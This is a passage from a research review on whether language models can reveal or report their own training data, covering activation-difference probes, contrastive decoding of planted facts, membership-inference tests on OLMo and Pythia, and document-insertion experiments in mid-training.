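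$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right].$$

The averages pointed toward the planted subject even though the web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning. When the researchers translated the averages into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the most informative token were relevant. They also added the averages to the models as steering vectors. A model trained on false baking facts, steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, wrote about a cake-baking method.

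Minder and colleagues then gave these activation results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. It identified the broad purpose of 82% of the models without asking them any questions, and 91% with five questions. With 50 questions but no activation results, it identified only 39%.

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant push toward baking lowers the loss on all of them. To test this, they took the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the original model's values. The loss on the planted documents rose in all three models tested. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of the three, as expected if the push helped only on the planted documents.

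Mixing ordinary text into the planted documents weakens the trace. Adding one web document for every ten planted ones reduced it substantially, and when the two were equal in number, GPT-5's descriptions never averaged above 2 out of 5. The mixing also weakened the models' belief in the planted facts, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B. Pretraining data is far more mixed, and even ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace.

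### Planted facts, and accidents of how they were written

The activation method mostly reveals the general subject. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered exact planted facts using only the two models' output probabilities. Their method, contrastive decoding, writes text one token at a time and scores each candidate *w* by

$$(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{tuned}}(w) - \beta\log p_{\text{original}}(w).$$

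They set *β* to 1, which makes the chance of choosing *w* proportional to *p*²_tuned / *p*_original. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "cake" and "people" a probability of 10% each, while the original gives "cake" 1% and "people" 10%. Contrastive decoding then makes "cake" ten times as likely as "people". A cutoff excludes words to which the fine-tuned model gives a low probability.

The researchers removed the chat format and started each text with nothing or with one word, such as "The". They generated 50 texts per model and had a language model infer the fine-tuning content from them. On a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 required at least two specific planted facts, the descriptions averaged 4 or more for 16 of 20 models. Descriptions based on the activation method averaged 2.42. Without the contrast (*β* = 0), Gemma 3 1B still averaged 3.71, so it often wrote out planted facts without being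 asked anything, while Qwen3-32B averaged only 1.82.

The recovered texts also contained details that nobody had meant to plant. The model that wrote the training documents had reused an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, across baking, drug approval, software, Kansas politics and Roman concrete, and the figure 47% across three of these subjects. Rodriguez appeared in 56.0% of the drug-approval documents and 48.0% of the texts recovered on that subject. For baking, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the recovered texts, so Brzozowski and colleagues could not have estimated from those texts how common she was in the training set.

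For 6 of the 20 models, the language model that read the texts concluded that the training data were synthetic, in some cases because the same author was an expert in incompatible fields. A fine-tuned model could correctly conclude the same about its own training data by inferring it from what it tends to write, without any memory of how the documents were made.

### Naming the subject without remembering a document

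A constant push toward a subject also affects the model's answers to questions about its training. Suppose the original model, asked what it was fine-tuned on, gives equal probability to 1,000 subjects, including "baking" at 0.1%. If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of "baking" by 1,000, its probability rises to about 50%. The same push would hardly affect the answer to a question about the capital of France, where it might raise the probability of "baking" from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model would therefore seem to know what it had been trained on while answering other questions normally.

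This answer would track training in the sense defined earlier but, like a description of a trained behavior, would contain no information about any particular document. A push toward the planted topic would also explain why Slocum and colleagues' models named that topic less often when their training data also included web text. Pretraining covers too many subjects to create such a push, so a model that can name its fine-tuning subject may have no comparable way to answer questions about its pretraining data.

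### Counting the copies of a sentence

Some developers publish their pretraining data, so researchers can count how often an ordinary text appears in it and test the model for traces of that text. Nik Khah used a public index to count exact copies of sentences in the training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. He measured the models' loss on sentences and did not ask the models about their training data. For sentences from the middle of six novels, loss was lower on a training sentence than on a sentence from outside the data 60% of the time (chance is 50%). Most of the outside sentences were training sentences with one word changed. The figure was no higher for sentences with hundreds of copies than for those with fewer than ten. It was 83% for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies.

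Famous lines may be easy to predict for other reasons, so Nik Khah also compared each sentence with itself. For 747 sentences *s*, he correlated the difference in loss between the two model families with the difference in their exposure:

$$L_{\text{OLMo}}(s) - L_{\text{Pythia}}(s) \quad\text{and}\quad \log\frac{c_{\text{OLMo}}(s)+1}{c_{\text{Pythia}}(s)+1},$$

where *c* is the number of copies. Within each novel, the rank correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion weights and −0.07 for those with about 13 billion, and the second figure could be due to chance. Exposure therefore explained less than 1% of the variation. The comparison does not work for famous lines, because they are common in both datasets. A strong signal appeared only where Nik Khah could not separate exposure from fame.

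The study also found that the models preferred an author's sentence to a version with one word changed in over 90% of pairs. The preference was about as strong for sentences with one copy in the training data as for those with a hundred. The author's word fits better, so a model asked in a verbal test to pick the sentence it was trained on could do very well without remembering either.

### Inserting documents into a real training run

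Banaei and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the training documents themselves. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, a stage called mid-training, and replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents from 7,814 matched pairs. The developer's own run served as a twin, since it had processed the same data in the same order except for the replacements. For each document *d*, they computed the gain

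$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{twin}}(d) - L_{\text{treated}}(d),$$

where *L* is the loss, then subtracted the gain of the document's withheld partner. This is again a measurement from outside.

Among 4,832 pairs that were new to the model and had one member inserted once, the average difference was 0.0221 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) per token. A typical token became about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is certainly real. But it varied so much between documents that a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If 0.2% of the candidate documents had been in training, more than 99 out of 100 flagged documents would be false alarms. More copies helped a great deal, as these results for scientific papers show:

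| Copies inserted | Average effect (nats per token) | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The percentages for repeated papers are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level.

The effect of a single exposure also faded. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Early and late documents still ended with about the same effect, because the learning rate fell steadily and early documents therefore had larger effects at first.

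Training on related text had a surprisingly large effect. Training on other scientific papers improved predictions of withheld papers by 0.0421 nats per token, which is more than the added improvement from including a paper itself. The FictionalQA models improved almost as much on withheld events as on events covered in their training data. If a *Quellmouth Courier* article is familiar to a model, the model may therefore have trained only on other articles from that newspaper.

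### Asking a model whether its answer is correct

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, come closer to a verbal report. They asked OLMo 2 models multiple-choice questions based on passages from the pretraining data and on news from after the data ended. They then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was correct. The 32-billion-weight model gave these results, in percent:

| Questions about | Answers correct | Judgments correct |
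|---|---:|---:|
| Academic text in the training data | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Web text in the training data | 80.2 | 79.7 |
| Names frequent in the training data | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Names that occur there once | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| Later news, first set | 43.6 | 54.8 |
| Later news, second set | 43.8 | 53.5 |

The LUMOS team concludes that the model can judge its own knowledge of trained content but loses this ability on new content. The table gives little support for the first claim. A model that approved every answer would have the same score in both columns, and in the first four rows the scores differ by at most 1.2 points. The 7-billion-parameter model seems to have tended to reject answers instead. Its judgments were right for 28.0% of the academic questions, and rejecting every answer would have scored about 24%. The team acknowledges that it did not account for how often the models said "correct".

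The news questions were also harder, because the team kept only those that all three of its models had failed in an open-ended form. Whether an answer is correct is also a different question from whether it was in the training data, since a model can be confident of a fact it inferred or unsure of one in its training data.

### What a faint trace means for verbal reports

A model's report comes from the same weights that produce its losses. If one exposure to a document barely changes the losses, there is little reason to expect the model to report reliably whether it trained on that document. The model also has no twin to compare itself with, which is the investigator's main advantage. The tests that Banaei and colleagues tried ranked an inserted document above a withheld one 77% of the time when they used the twin, but only 52% to 57% of the time without a second model.

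This isn't a strict limit, because a model can learn a single fact with little change in its average loss over the whole document. Suppose training on the *Courier* article makes "November 1974" 100 times as probable after a mention of the collapse. That is a gain of 4.6 nats, but averaged over an article of 4,096 tokens it is only 0.0011 nats per token, a twentieth of the average effect of one insertion. A direct question about the date could still show that the model had learned it. For a document that a model processed once, a correct detail it couldn't have guessed is therefore much better evidence than a confident yes when asked whether it had seen the document.

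Reports about whole collections may have a better basis. With the twin available, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time. But when they compared 13 papers that had never been used in training with posts from a question-and-answer website, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A model asked about a newspaper's archive could easily make the same mistake.

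### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly included documents in pretraining and then asked the finished model about them. Researchers could apply the Quellmouth and Dunmarrow design to pretraining, using many pairs of articles and varying how many copies they insert and when. They would then turn the model into an assistant and ask it what happened in each town, how it knows, and whether it was trained on each article. Randomly choosing which article in each pair to include matters even for invented text, because Liu and colleagues found that a model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on that exact passage.

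Earlier papers have already run parts of the experiment. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) inserted documents about an invented dish into the pretraining of models with 160 million weights. Each run took about two hours of GPU time, but models that small would struggle to answer questions about their training. *Apertus* (2025) and *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describe larger runs that included book passages between 1 and 128 times.

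The *Hubble* models would be a good base for studying repetition, because Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, loss-based tests were close to chance at detecting texts inserted once and nearly perfect at 64 copies. For some pairs of sentences with the same meaning, only one wording went into training, so a researcher could ask the model which wording it had read, and knowing the fact would not help it answer. The models would first need training to follow instructions.

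Banaei and colleagues have already done this for both the treated model and its twin, and 89% of the average effect survived. However, the effect's strength in individual pairs changed a lot, with a correlation of only 0.32 between before and after. Researchers could ask both models the same questions now, although this would test mid-training rather than a full pretraining run. With 4,832 pairs, they could probably detect a gap of about three percentage points between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

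If the answers showed no such gap, the researchers could train the treated model to report on half of the pairs and test it on the rest, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with training stages.
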